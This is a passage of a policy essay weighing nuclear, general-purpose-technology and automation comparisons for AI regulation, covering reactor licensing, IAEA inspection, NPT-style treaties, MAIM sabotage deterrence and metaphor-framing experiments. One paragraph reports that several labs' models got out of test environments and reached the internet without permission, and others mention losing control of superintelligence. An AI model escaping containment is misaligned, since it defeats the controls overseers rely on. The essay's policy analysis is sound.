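# Is AI like nuclear weapons, a new general-purpose technology, or automation? The comparisons behind AI policy

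## What the three comparisons claim and how an analogy can support a policy

People who argue about how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often use one of three comparisons with older technologies. Those who make the nuclear comparison think governments should treat advanced AI as they treat nuclear weapons, nuclear materials or nuclear power. Those who make the new-technology comparison see AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that, like steam power and electricity, is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Those who make the automation comparison think AI extends existing software and does existing tasks more cheaply, so existing rules mostly suffice.

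The three comparisons lead to different answers on whether a company may release a new frontier model without anyone's approval. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. To make one, a company uses a very large amount of calculation, or compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The calculation adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. A company can release a model by keeping the weights and selling access over the internet, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

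A person who reasons from nuclear power would say no, because the company should first have to convince an authority that the model is safe enough, and the authority should be able to refuse. A person who reasons from electricity would mostly say yes, because nobody could have listed electricity's uses and dangers in advance, and societies coped by writing wiring codes and training electricians as problems appeared. A person who reasons from office software would question why the law should focus on release. If a bank uses the model to turn down loan applicants, lending law already applies to the bank, and releasing the model has no more legal significance than releasing a spreadsheet program.

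In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares the three views, which he calls risk, transformation and continuity. Under the risk lens, AI resembles nuclear technology "in terms of consequences rather than physics". Some failures would be catastrophic and irreversible; his examples include runaway automation and the use of generative models for biological or cyber attacks. The same model may help design both a drug and a pathogen, and its developers often cannot explain why it behaves as it does. He therefore proposes safety cases (documented arguments by developers that their systems are safe enough), outside audits, incident reports, tracking of compute, and export controls. He thinks arms-control treaties may be too slow because AI has far lower barriers to entry than fission.

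The transformation lens compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over physical work. AI takes over parts of cognitive work, task by task more than job by job. Makrehchi expects disruption in the short run and growth in the long run, with institutions deciding who gains. The policies he links to this lens are retraining, wage insurance, competition rules for platforms, open standards and public provision of compute. None requires developers to ask permission before releasing a system. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", defend a more developed version of this view.

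Under the continuity lens, AI is the fourth wave of computing, after the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. Makrehchi argues that in each wave, use spread widely while production stayed with a few firms, costs fell, and people gave up privacy for convenience. He also calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history, but his evidence is weaker than it sounds because he compares shares of the world's population (about half online by 2018, over 60% with smartphones by 2020) with a raw count of AI users in the hundreds of millions. Advocates of the automation comparison go further than he does, inferring from AI's continuity with earlier software that existing law is enough. Makrehchi, by contrast, thinks each wave of computing made privacy worse and that AI may do so again.

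Makrehchi considers the three lenses compatible, and as descriptions they are. A technology can carry a small chance of catastrophe, reorganise the labour market and come from a handful of firms at the same time. The lenses are harder to combine as answers to the release question, because the company either needs approval or does not. He proposes ordinary standards, audits and liability for most applications, and stricter measures for extreme ones, including capability thresholds, staged deployment and kill switches. This seems sensible, but it leaves room for disagreement over which models belong in the extreme class. Somebody still has to decide that before release, and the same general model can both answer customer complaints and search for software vulnerabilities.

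He does say what evidence would help. AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies, on his account, as long as:

- simple scaling models, which predict performance from the resources that go into training, keep working;
- AI systems do not materially improve their own training or deployment without human oversight;
- audits and incident reports reduce harm faster than harm grows;
- compute, energy and data remain scarce;
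- labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, and are not overwhelmed within months.

These tests have no numerical thresholds, so two people could score the same year differently. They are still more useful than his historical argument, in which he lists seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and observes that societies eventually absorbed them all. The list is weak evidence because a society that had failed to absorb such a shock would probably not have survived to compile one.

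### When an analogy supports a policy

An argument that runs from an earlier technology to a policy for AI has more steps than people usually state:

1. In the earlier case, the policy had a good result.
2. It had that result because the earlier technology had certain features.
3. AI has those features too.
4. AI has no further feature that would stop the policy from working.

Public arguments tend to include only the first step and a general resemblance. But the case for a policy depends mainly on the second and third steps, and the second is a causal claim about history that can easily be wrong. The scheme also shows which objections count: a difference between AI and uranium matters only if it affects a feature on which the policy depended. Radioactivity, for example, has no bearing on whether an official can read a safety case, but it matters a good deal if inspectors relied on radiation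 to find hidden sites.

Under reactor licensing, an authority reviews the design and the site before the operator may start the plant. This works partly because there are few reactors, so the authority's staff can study each one closely. Reactors are also so large that construction takes years, which lets the review finish before any harm could begin. And an operator could hardly run one in secret, so the authority can enforce a refusal.

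Training a frontier model shares some of these features, at least for now, because it takes a great deal of compute in data centres that few companies can afford. A finished model shares almost none of them, because its weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Makrehchi himself notes that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. The reactor comparison therefore gives decent support to licensing the training run or the first release. It gives very little support to licensing possession, and even less to any plan that relies on recalling a model after publication.

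Licensing also depends on the examiner knowing what to look for. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor core overheats and test a design against the list. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) object that testing and certification schemes like those for nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines assume risks that can be specified and contained in advance, which fits badly with systems that adapt and generate new content. If they are right, an AI licensing office could have full legal powers and still not know when to refuse a license. I think licensing could still work, since an office could begin with the dangers that people can already name, but the objection weakens the case for basing it on reactor licensing.

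Makrehchi's phrase about consequences and physics seems more important than he suggests. If AI's consequences resemble those of nuclear weapons, that is a reason to want to control it. But whether control would work depends on the physics, or its equivalent in software, and in that respect AI is only partly like nuclear weapons.

The other two comparisons have to pass the same four-step test, although people who call the nuclear comparison far-fetched sometimes treat their own as the default. If adaptation worked for electricity because the change took decades and accidents such as house fires were local, the comparison supports the same approach to AI only if AI also brings slow change and local accidents. If existing law copes with spreadsheets because a person decides what to do with the output and a court can identify that person, the comparison supports relying on existing law for AI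 only if there is such a person for AI as well.

A copyright dispute over image generators, described in Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), shows how an analogy can be tested. The plaintiffs called the generators sophisticated collage tools that hold compressed copies of the pictures in their training data. Critics answered that current models hold no such copies and are better compared to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. If the collage comparison holds, the developer has copied protected work, whereas under the inspector comparison copyright law either does not cover the training or permits it as fair use. Which comparison is better depends largely on what the models' weights contain, and people can investigate that without settling what AI is "like". An inference based on a metaphor can be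 wrong even if, as Maas writes, the metaphor itself can only be more or less suitable to a purpose.

### Four uses of an analogy

How much likeness an argument needs depends on what the speaker wants from the comparison.

An analogy can support a prediction only if the same mechanism operates in both cases. Makrehchi observes that mass production displaced mid-priced craft goods, leaving cheap factory goods and expensive bespoke ones. He expects AI to do the same to knowledge work, making routine drafting nearly free while trusted judgement commands a premium. His forecast depends on unit costs falling and buyers still paying for trust, and it doesn't establish what a government should do about the result.

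Using the earlier case as a policy template is more demanding, because all four steps have to hold. Maas gives an example in which they may not. Regulators who describe AI systems as "products" imply that product-safety law fits them, but that law can miss risks that arise during development and harms to fundamental rights that do not resemble consumer injuries.

An analogy needs much less similarity to serve as a warning. In early debates about nanotechnology, people brought up asbestos, and the comparison was worth raising on the strength of one similarity, that a useful material might turn out to harm people in a way nobody had checked. Such a warning gives a reason to investigate the harm but cannot show how likely it is.

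An analogy can also widen the range of options people will consider. After 1945, governments seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The plan failed, but the fact that they discussed it makes a similar proposal for AI harder to dismiss as unthinkable. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) defends the nuclear comparison because of uses like these, despite the differences between the technologies.

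A speaker can misuse an analogy by justifying it for one purpose and then relying on it for another. Nuclear history could contain a good warning for AI even if nuclear institutions are a poor template for governing it. A fair amount of the disagreement over the nuclear comparison seems to come from confusing these two uses.

### Whether comparisons sway people

The three comparisons in this debate are a small selection. Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI lists 55, in five groups: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, and what side effects it has. Nuclear weapons and "the new electricity" are both in the group about what AI is for, while "just better algorithms" is in the group about what AI is. This is one reason people can hold two of them without contradiction. Academic writing on these comparisons has grown quickly since that survey, and the blog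 Making Science Public (2025) counts dozens of papers and several conference collections.

Legal systems can also use several comparisons at once. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that in the United States, Bitcoin and other digital assets are property for tax purposes, commodities for one regulator, and securities whenever they meet the legal test for an investment contract. They regard the same habit in AI policy as an "analogy trap" that produces an incoherent patchwork. A more charitable reading is that a tax office and a securities regulator care about different features of the same object, and each picks the comparison that fits the feature its own rules concern.

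The choice of comparison plausibly steers policy. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, the Johnson administration's 1965 argument over Vietnam was fundamentally about which past case Vietnam resembled, Munich or Korea. But this anecdote can't show whether the analogies shaped people's views or only justified views they already held. Experiments can separate these effects, and the best-known ones are about crime.

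Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read one that described it as a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote what the city should do. Among those who read "beast", 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who read "virus". When asked which part of the report had influenced them, most students pointed to the statistics and only 3% named the metaphor.

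Their later experiments, with people recruited online, narrowed down the cause. Changing a single word still produced a gap, 71% against 54%. Asking people for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" before they read a neutral report produced no gap, so having the word in mind was not enough. When the experimenters asked which topic people wanted to investigate further, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose policing or prisons, but the difference disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand the information that follows it. Their 2013 paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, reports that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies, and even among those who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

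Other researchers then had difficulty finding the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, noted that the original studies had no neutral version and did not measure people's opinions beforehand. They added a version that called crime simply "a problem" and ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two were enforcement measures. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people in the analysis, the averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem", which is no meaningful effect. Reading about crime did change people's rankings in the two experiments that measured opinion before and after. In the first American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15, whatever the wording.

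In reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) argued in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), an earlier sample of only 35 people had rated these programmes at 59, while a new sample in 2014 rated them at 37. When they counted that option as reform, they found a framing effect in the large 2014 experiment after all. Recoding an answer after a null result invites suspicion, but they also ran two new experiments with more than 500 people in each, one of which left the disputed option out, and report that the effect returned in both.

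A German replication did not settle the question. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and found more enforcement proposals in the beast group (one-tailed p = 0.034) when they excluded the 26% of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally. When they counted those answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant.

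I think a single metaphor probably has a small effect under some conditions, and that the 18-point gap in the first experiment is a high estimate. Even in that experiment, most of the virus group wanted enforcement. It is hard to infer much about AI policy from these results. Fewer people have settled opinions about frontier models than about crime, so a comparison might influence their views on AI more. On the other hand, each participant in the framing experiments read one metaphor once, with nobody to contradict it, while a legislator hears rival witnesses compare AI to nuclear weapons and to electricity in the same week.

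In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng and colleagues ask members of the public for their own metaphors for AI. They reason that people struggle to put their view of such a complicated system into words, and that ordinary survey questions miss much of it. Collecting metaphors can show which comparisons are common, but an experiment is needed to show whether swapping one for another would change the policy someone favours.

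## The case for treating advanced AI like nuclear technology

The nuclear comparison combines four claims about AI, and a person can accept some and reject others. Advanced AI might cause irreversible, catastrophic harm, rivals might neglect safety as they race to build it, civilian and military uses might depend on the same inputs, and the scientists who build it might see the danger before the public does. In *Foreign Policy*, Chakravorti (2026) combines several of these claims. He thinks people should compare AI with nuclear weapons before comparing it with electrification or the Industrial Revolution, because AI poses similar systemic risks and needs similar coordination, and because the early years of both technologies brought brinkmanship, speculation and inadequate institutions.

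### The claims taken separately

The best-known warning of an AI catastrophe is a one-sentence statement from May 2023, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Klyman and Piliero, who quote it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), add that Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. The statement does not give a probability or explain how extinction would happen, and signing it did not commit anyone to copying nuclear institutions. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford University's centre for international security, objects to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, on the grounds that this invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

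The claim about racing draws as much on game theory as on history. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each has reason to betray the other. Two AI companies, or the United States and China, might both be safer if they slowed down, but whichever slowed alone could lose. Players who face each other repeatedly can reach a stable arrangement, and Kluth thinks Cold War deterrence worked that way. He fears that AI is closer to Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

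According to Hatz, most scholars avoid calling AI as a whole an arms race because it is not a weapon system. But a race to develop it can still do harm. She describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. In that model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the claim about shared inputs when he likens the most powerful models to nuclear material that people could turn into weapons. A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which Minval published in Russian, reports the remark. His comparison is more exact than Musk's. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while bombs use about 90%, and a plant that has reached the lower figure has already done most of the enrichment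 work needed to reach the higher one. Something similar may hold for a general model, since training that makes it good at repairing software probably also makes it better at breaking in. This is a reason to control who holds the material, a narrower aim than banning the technology.

The fourth claim rests on one case. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilárd, warning President Roosevelt that uranium research could lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". Amodei has compared himself with Szilárd and recommends a history of the bomb to his staff. Szilárd's colleagues, though, could check for themselves whether a chain reaction was plausible, because physicists had just measured the neutrons that a splitting uranium atom releases. AI researchers who fear a catastrophe disagree with each other and with many colleagues about what the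 equivalent mechanism would be.

The four claims favour different policies. A large possible harm is a reason to check each system before anyone runs it. A race is a reason for countries to coordinate, because one that slows down alone may only fall behind. Dual use is a reason to control who gets the inputs. If insiders see the danger first, governments should act before voters ask them to.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

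Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI, and selected 43. They fall into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Domestic safety regulation is the newest area, and she finds its contributors the most optimistic because they think AI regulators can adapt frameworks that already work elsewhere.

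Hatz finds that much of the literature comparing AI to nuclear technology does not depend on the two being closely similar. Hatz accepts the differences that critics usually list: AI is software, private firms build it, it changes quickly, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. But concepts such as deterrence and stability still help researchers describe a rivalry between AI powers precisely, including how it differs from the Cold War. If a policy worked for uranium but would fail for software, finding out why is also useful.

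This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history. It is weaker evidence of how good the comparison is, because Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear domain, and people who saw no lessons there would rarely have written one. It also gives little support for copying a nuclear institution outright, because that requires a much closer likeness.

### Licensing, as for reactors

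Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, named after the agency that licenses American reactors. A company that wants to run a reactor goes through roughly these steps:

1. It submits a safety analysis covering the design, the site and the accidents that the plant must withstand, such as a broken pipe that drains cooling water from the core.
2. The commission's staff question the analysis, and a committee of independent experts reviews it. Members of the public who would be affected can contest it at a hearing.
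3. The commission grants or refuses the licence. Under the older of its two procedures it decides twice, once before construction and once before operation.
4. Inspectors stay at the plant while it runs, and the commission can order a shutdown.

The operator has the burden of proof. If the commission can't tell whether the plant is safe, the plant does not start.

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, call the equivalent for AI "affirmative safety". A developer would have to show that its activities keep certain risks below preset limits. For example, it would test whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. The developer would then write up the evidence and wait for a decision before training or releasing the model.

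Government review could delay an AI model's release for a long time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about three and a half years to review NuScale's small reactor design, finishing in 2020. Developers now replace their best models within months, so even a six-month review could use up much of a model's commercial life. An AI office could shorten the wait by reviewing evidence during training.

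The risk limit itself is a harder problem. American regulators aim for reactors whose cores would suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and engineers can estimate that frequency by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a neural network. An AI regulator would have to rely on tests and judgement to license systems, at least at first, and should expect to approve more unsafe systems and reject more safe ones than a reactor regulator.

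Other parts of reactor law would slow the release of AI models less. Nuclear liability regimes often make the operator liable for an accident, cap that liability and require insurance. Trout, another researcher in Hatz's review, considers these regimes as precedents for AI catastrophes. Under such a rule, a developer could release a model as soon as it found an insurer. Incident reporting would not delay the first release, but it might delay the second.

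### Inspection, as by the IAEA

In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. They proposed an international authority that could inspect and audit any project above some threshold of capability or compute, test it against safety standards and restrict its deployment. Projects below the threshold, including open-source ones, would be exempt.

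UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has cited the IAEA as a guiding example, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. OpenAI has since called for a US-led global coalition on AI safety, Ruberry reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*).

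Altman still has the agency in mind. According to a report by The Information that Inc. Russia retold in October 2026, he described three possible futures to OpenAI's staff. In one, an IAEA-like body audits AI systems and tracks compute and energy use. In another, the large laboratories merge into or work under a single organisation that supplies models to member countries. Altman traced this idea to Hassabis, who had modelled it on the physics laboratory CERN. In the third, one developer becomes so strong that it stops providing compute to everyone else. According to the report, Altman also complained that few people have proposed speed limits for AI development and that almost none of the proposals would work.

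The real IAEA does much less than the proposed one. A state that has accepted safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection, declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Plant operators keep accounts of the material, and inspectors check those accounts against what is there, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves anything between visits. They are looking for the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium. If the figures don't add up, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council, but the agency does not decide whether a reactor may start.

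People who propose an "IAEA for AI" often want an agency far more powerful than the IAEA. An agency with only the IAEA's powers would hardly slow the release of a model. Developers would declare their large training runs, keep records and let inspectors check them while they kept operating. OpenAI's founders wanted an agency that could also restrict deployment. National regulators have that power over reactors because they license them, but no international body does.

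Inspection also depends on access. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% on 13 June 2025. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) relates that in September 2026 the agency reported it could no longer determine the size, composition or whereabouts of the stock without information and access. This does not prove that anyone diverted the uranium, and the agency is still useful if it can say exactly what it no longer knows, but it cannot force Iran to restore access. AI inspectors would also need something to count, and most proposals choose chips, which raises separate difficulties.

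### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two groups. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons for the time being, but must not give them to anyone and promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members agree not to build the bomb and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they get a right to civilian nuclear technology and help in using it. An op-ed carried by ArcaMax presents this exchange as an inspiration for restraining superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in every domain), because AI also has many beneficial uses.

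Several researchers have proposed nonproliferation schemes for AI. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind proposed that only states with adequate domestic regulation should have powerful chips. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", as Hatz describes it, participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that stay out. Emery-Xu and colleagues want an "NPT+" that would allow limited spread of advanced AI, with norms for its use.

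A treaty of this kind would restrict open-weight release the most. Under the NPT, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and publishing a model's weights transfers the model to every state and private person. A company could still sell access to a model that it runs on its own computers. That access might even be the benefit that states without frontier developers receive in return for their restraint.

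According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the further spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no such shared understanding about AI yet. States without frontier developers might also want more from an AI treaty than access, since many NPT members complain that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have been slow to disarm. A treaty that let two countries keep the best models for ever would give the others a similar grievance from the start.

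### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang took a different idea from the Cold War. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. MAIM is supposed to work as follows:

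1. A state that built superintelligence first could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
2. The rivals therefore have reason to stop it before it succeeds.
3. They can do so, because AI projects are vulnerable to spying, insider sabotage, cyberattack and, as a last resort, missiles aimed at data centres.
4. Every state knows this, so none makes an open bid for superintelligence.

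Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already largely describes the position of the AI powers, and want states to make it more stable, for instance by agreeing on which projects would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities. The scheme slows the most ambitious training runs by making a government afraid that a rival would attack its country's data centres. Unlike a licence, it requires nothing of a developer that releases an ordinary model.

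Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and it can wait for certainty because its submarines would survive. Under MAIM, it has to strike before a rival finishes its AI project, based on an estimate of the rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a government may not know how close a rival is, so it could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the RAND Corporation also doubted the parallel with nuclear deterrence. Defenders can answer that large data centres are visible to satellites and that information leaks from AI laboratories. This is reasonable as long as progress depends on very large sites, but it fails if better algorithms matter more than additional data centres.

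The better precedent may be Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and historians disagree about whether it worked. The *Foreign Affairs* essay counts Iraq among the programmes that Israeli air strikes destroyed. *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret and more determined weapons programme. If AI powers reacted as Iraq did, sabotage would push the work into hidden sites, where nobody could inspect it.

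Writers who use nuclear vocabulary can even give opposite advice here. Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centres to remain vulnerable to attack, while, according to Hatz's review, Baum and colleagues suggest that rival AI powers might coexist if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

### The Manhattan Project as a model

Licences, inspections, treaties and even MAIM are meant to restrain AI development, but American officials have also used the nuclear comparison to argue for speeding it up. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI first. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the Secretary of Energy, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". Rebecca Gibbons quotes both in a September 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, and recalls that signing the 1939 letter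 became Einstein's greatest regret.

The history of the Manhattan Project weakens the case for racing to build advanced AI. The project's founders feared a German bomb, but by late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near one. The work went on, and the United States used the weapon against Japan. Secrecy also failed to preserve the American lead. Soviet spies passed on the design, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Ord, whose study Hatz summarises, concludes that an AI project with the same security would leak too, and would have little time for safety work just before the final step. If so, a plan to build a lead first and use it for safety later may not work.

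A government project would be secret, so the public would get new models later or never, even though training would go faster. People who worry mainly about misuse by criminals might welcome this, but it would offer little to those who fear that nobody will be able to control the system.

### Objections to the comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that AI, as a general-purpose technology, differs so fundamentally from nuclear technology that policy should not start from the comparison. Governments can keep bombs out of nearly everyone's hands with little harm to the economy, because a bomb has no civilian use. But withholding a capable general model also keeps it from hospitals and software firms.

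Advocates of the nuclear comparison can reply that nuclear technology is also dual-use, and that they want to control only the most capable models. This reply is a better defense of a check before a model's first release, which delays the civilian benefits, than of a rule about who may ever hold a model, which can permanently remove them. Gibbons contrasts the American military, which aims to keep every nuclear weapon "safe, secure, and under positive control", with AI companies, which earn money by spreading their product as widely as they can. She argues that if models are as dangerous as some of their makers believe, they need the same custody as nuclear weapons, but she questions whether that is still possible.

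Another difference is that states built nuclear weapons and still control them, while commercial firms, as the *Foreign Affairs* essay stresses, now develop AI faster than governments regulate it. Private ownership weakens the case for treaties more than the case for licences, since private utilities own most American reactors and the government still licenses them. It may even strengthen the case for licences. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him and officers can refuse an unlawful order, but a chief executive who decides to release a model faces few comparable checks.

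Public control brings its own dangers, because the state can punish a company for restricting how its technology is used. When Anthropic refused to relax its limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, the Department of Defense declared the company a "supply chain risk". Courts have found that declaration unlawful.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay also points out that AI has had no Hiroshima. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that models got out of test environments and reached the internet without permission. These incidents alarmed officials but caused no large-scale damage, and according to the essay, they probably cannot create lasting pressure for oversight.

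Yet Hiroshima did not produce agreement either. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international authority control of fissionable raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to secure American dominance. The IAEA was not founded until 1957, and the NPT took effect only in 1970. Domestic reactor licensing was much easier to establish than international control. Congress opened civilian nuclear power to private firms in 1954 and required licences from the beginning, a quarter of a century before the accident at Three Mile Island. A country can therefore license a technology before a disaster, at least while the industry is young and wants the state's help.

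In 1963 President Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, but today there are nine. Admirers of the NPT usually credit the treaty, but Minval's translation of the *Foreign Affairs* essay gives a more mixed account. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted the bomb badly enough to get it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American planners prepared an invasion without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were on the island, and a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo.

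It is impossible to measure how much of this was luck, because there is only one history to examine. The treaty probably helped, since the United States can more easily pressure an ally that has signed a promise. Still, a system that came so close to failure in its second decade is weak evidence that a copy would keep AI safe. The danger has not passed, either. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals.

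Verification was a problem for nuclear arms control from the start. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings for AI with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the United States wanted about seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept three at most. The two countries banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside, and went on testing underground. If AI follows that pattern, the first agreements will cover whatever outsiders can observe, which may not be the most dangerous part.

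Some critics oppose international agreements altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could amplify a state's power. That power would also tempt a rival to cheat, so their objection is strongest for agreements that are hard to verify. It hardly applies to domestic rules. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, conclude that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task, as it was with nuclear weapons, and should come before international frameworks. The nuclear record supports that order, since American reactor licensing came before the IAEA and long before the NPT.

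### The opposite lesson from nuclear power

Opponents of AI regulation draw a different lesson from nuclear history. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen blamed the precautionary principle for holding back civilian nuclear power and called this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". On this view, strict rules made reactors unaffordable, so countries burned coal instead and people died from the smoke.

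Good evidence supports the last part. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) examines the closure of German reactors after the Fukushima accident. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and the paper estimates the social cost at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mainly from deaths due to air pollution. But Germany closed those reactors by political decision, so the study measures what a country loses without reactors and doesn't show whether safety rules made them too expensive to build.

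Studies of construction costs give mixed evidence on whether regulation made nuclear power expensive. American costs rose steeply, and utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and the end of the century. But costs were climbing before Three Mile Island, and utilities also cancelled orders because electricity demand was growing more slowly and interest rates were high. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers 349 reactors in seven countries, found much milder increases in many countries than in the United States, and falling costs in South Korea. Since all seven countries license reactors, licensing alone cannot explain the American increase. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the figures leave out interest during construction. This is a serious omission because delay is one of the main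 ways regulation raises costs.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the rise in American construction costs. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising labour. Some of the supervisors were there to document compliance with regulations, so the study cannot give a clean percentage for regulation's share of the increase. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that. *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found that costs also rose in France as it built more reactors, despite having one state-owned utility, standard designs and little litigation. Later work with better data found a smaller rise.

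Strict regulation therefore seems to have been one cause among several, and it did the most damage where the rules changed while plants were half built. AI developers face less of this danger because they don't have to rebuild a physical plant to meet a new test, but a review with no deadline could do similar harm to a company whose product is outdated within months. Refusing a licence also does less harm when last year's model is still on sale, because the country loses only the improvement over the old model, whereas cancelling a reactor loses all the electricity it would have produced. The loss from delaying a model could still be large if the improvement would have led to something like a new drug.

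Licensing could also protect the companies that already have licences. According to Inc. Russia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia oppose a standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up, because they say such rules mainly shield the market leaders from competition. Both men have a commercial interest in that argument, but fixed compliance costs do burden small firms more. A threshold that exempts smaller models would help most small firms, but not a newcomer trying to build a frontier model, which would need the same licence as OpenAI and have less money to get it.

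## The case for treating AI as a new general-purpose technology

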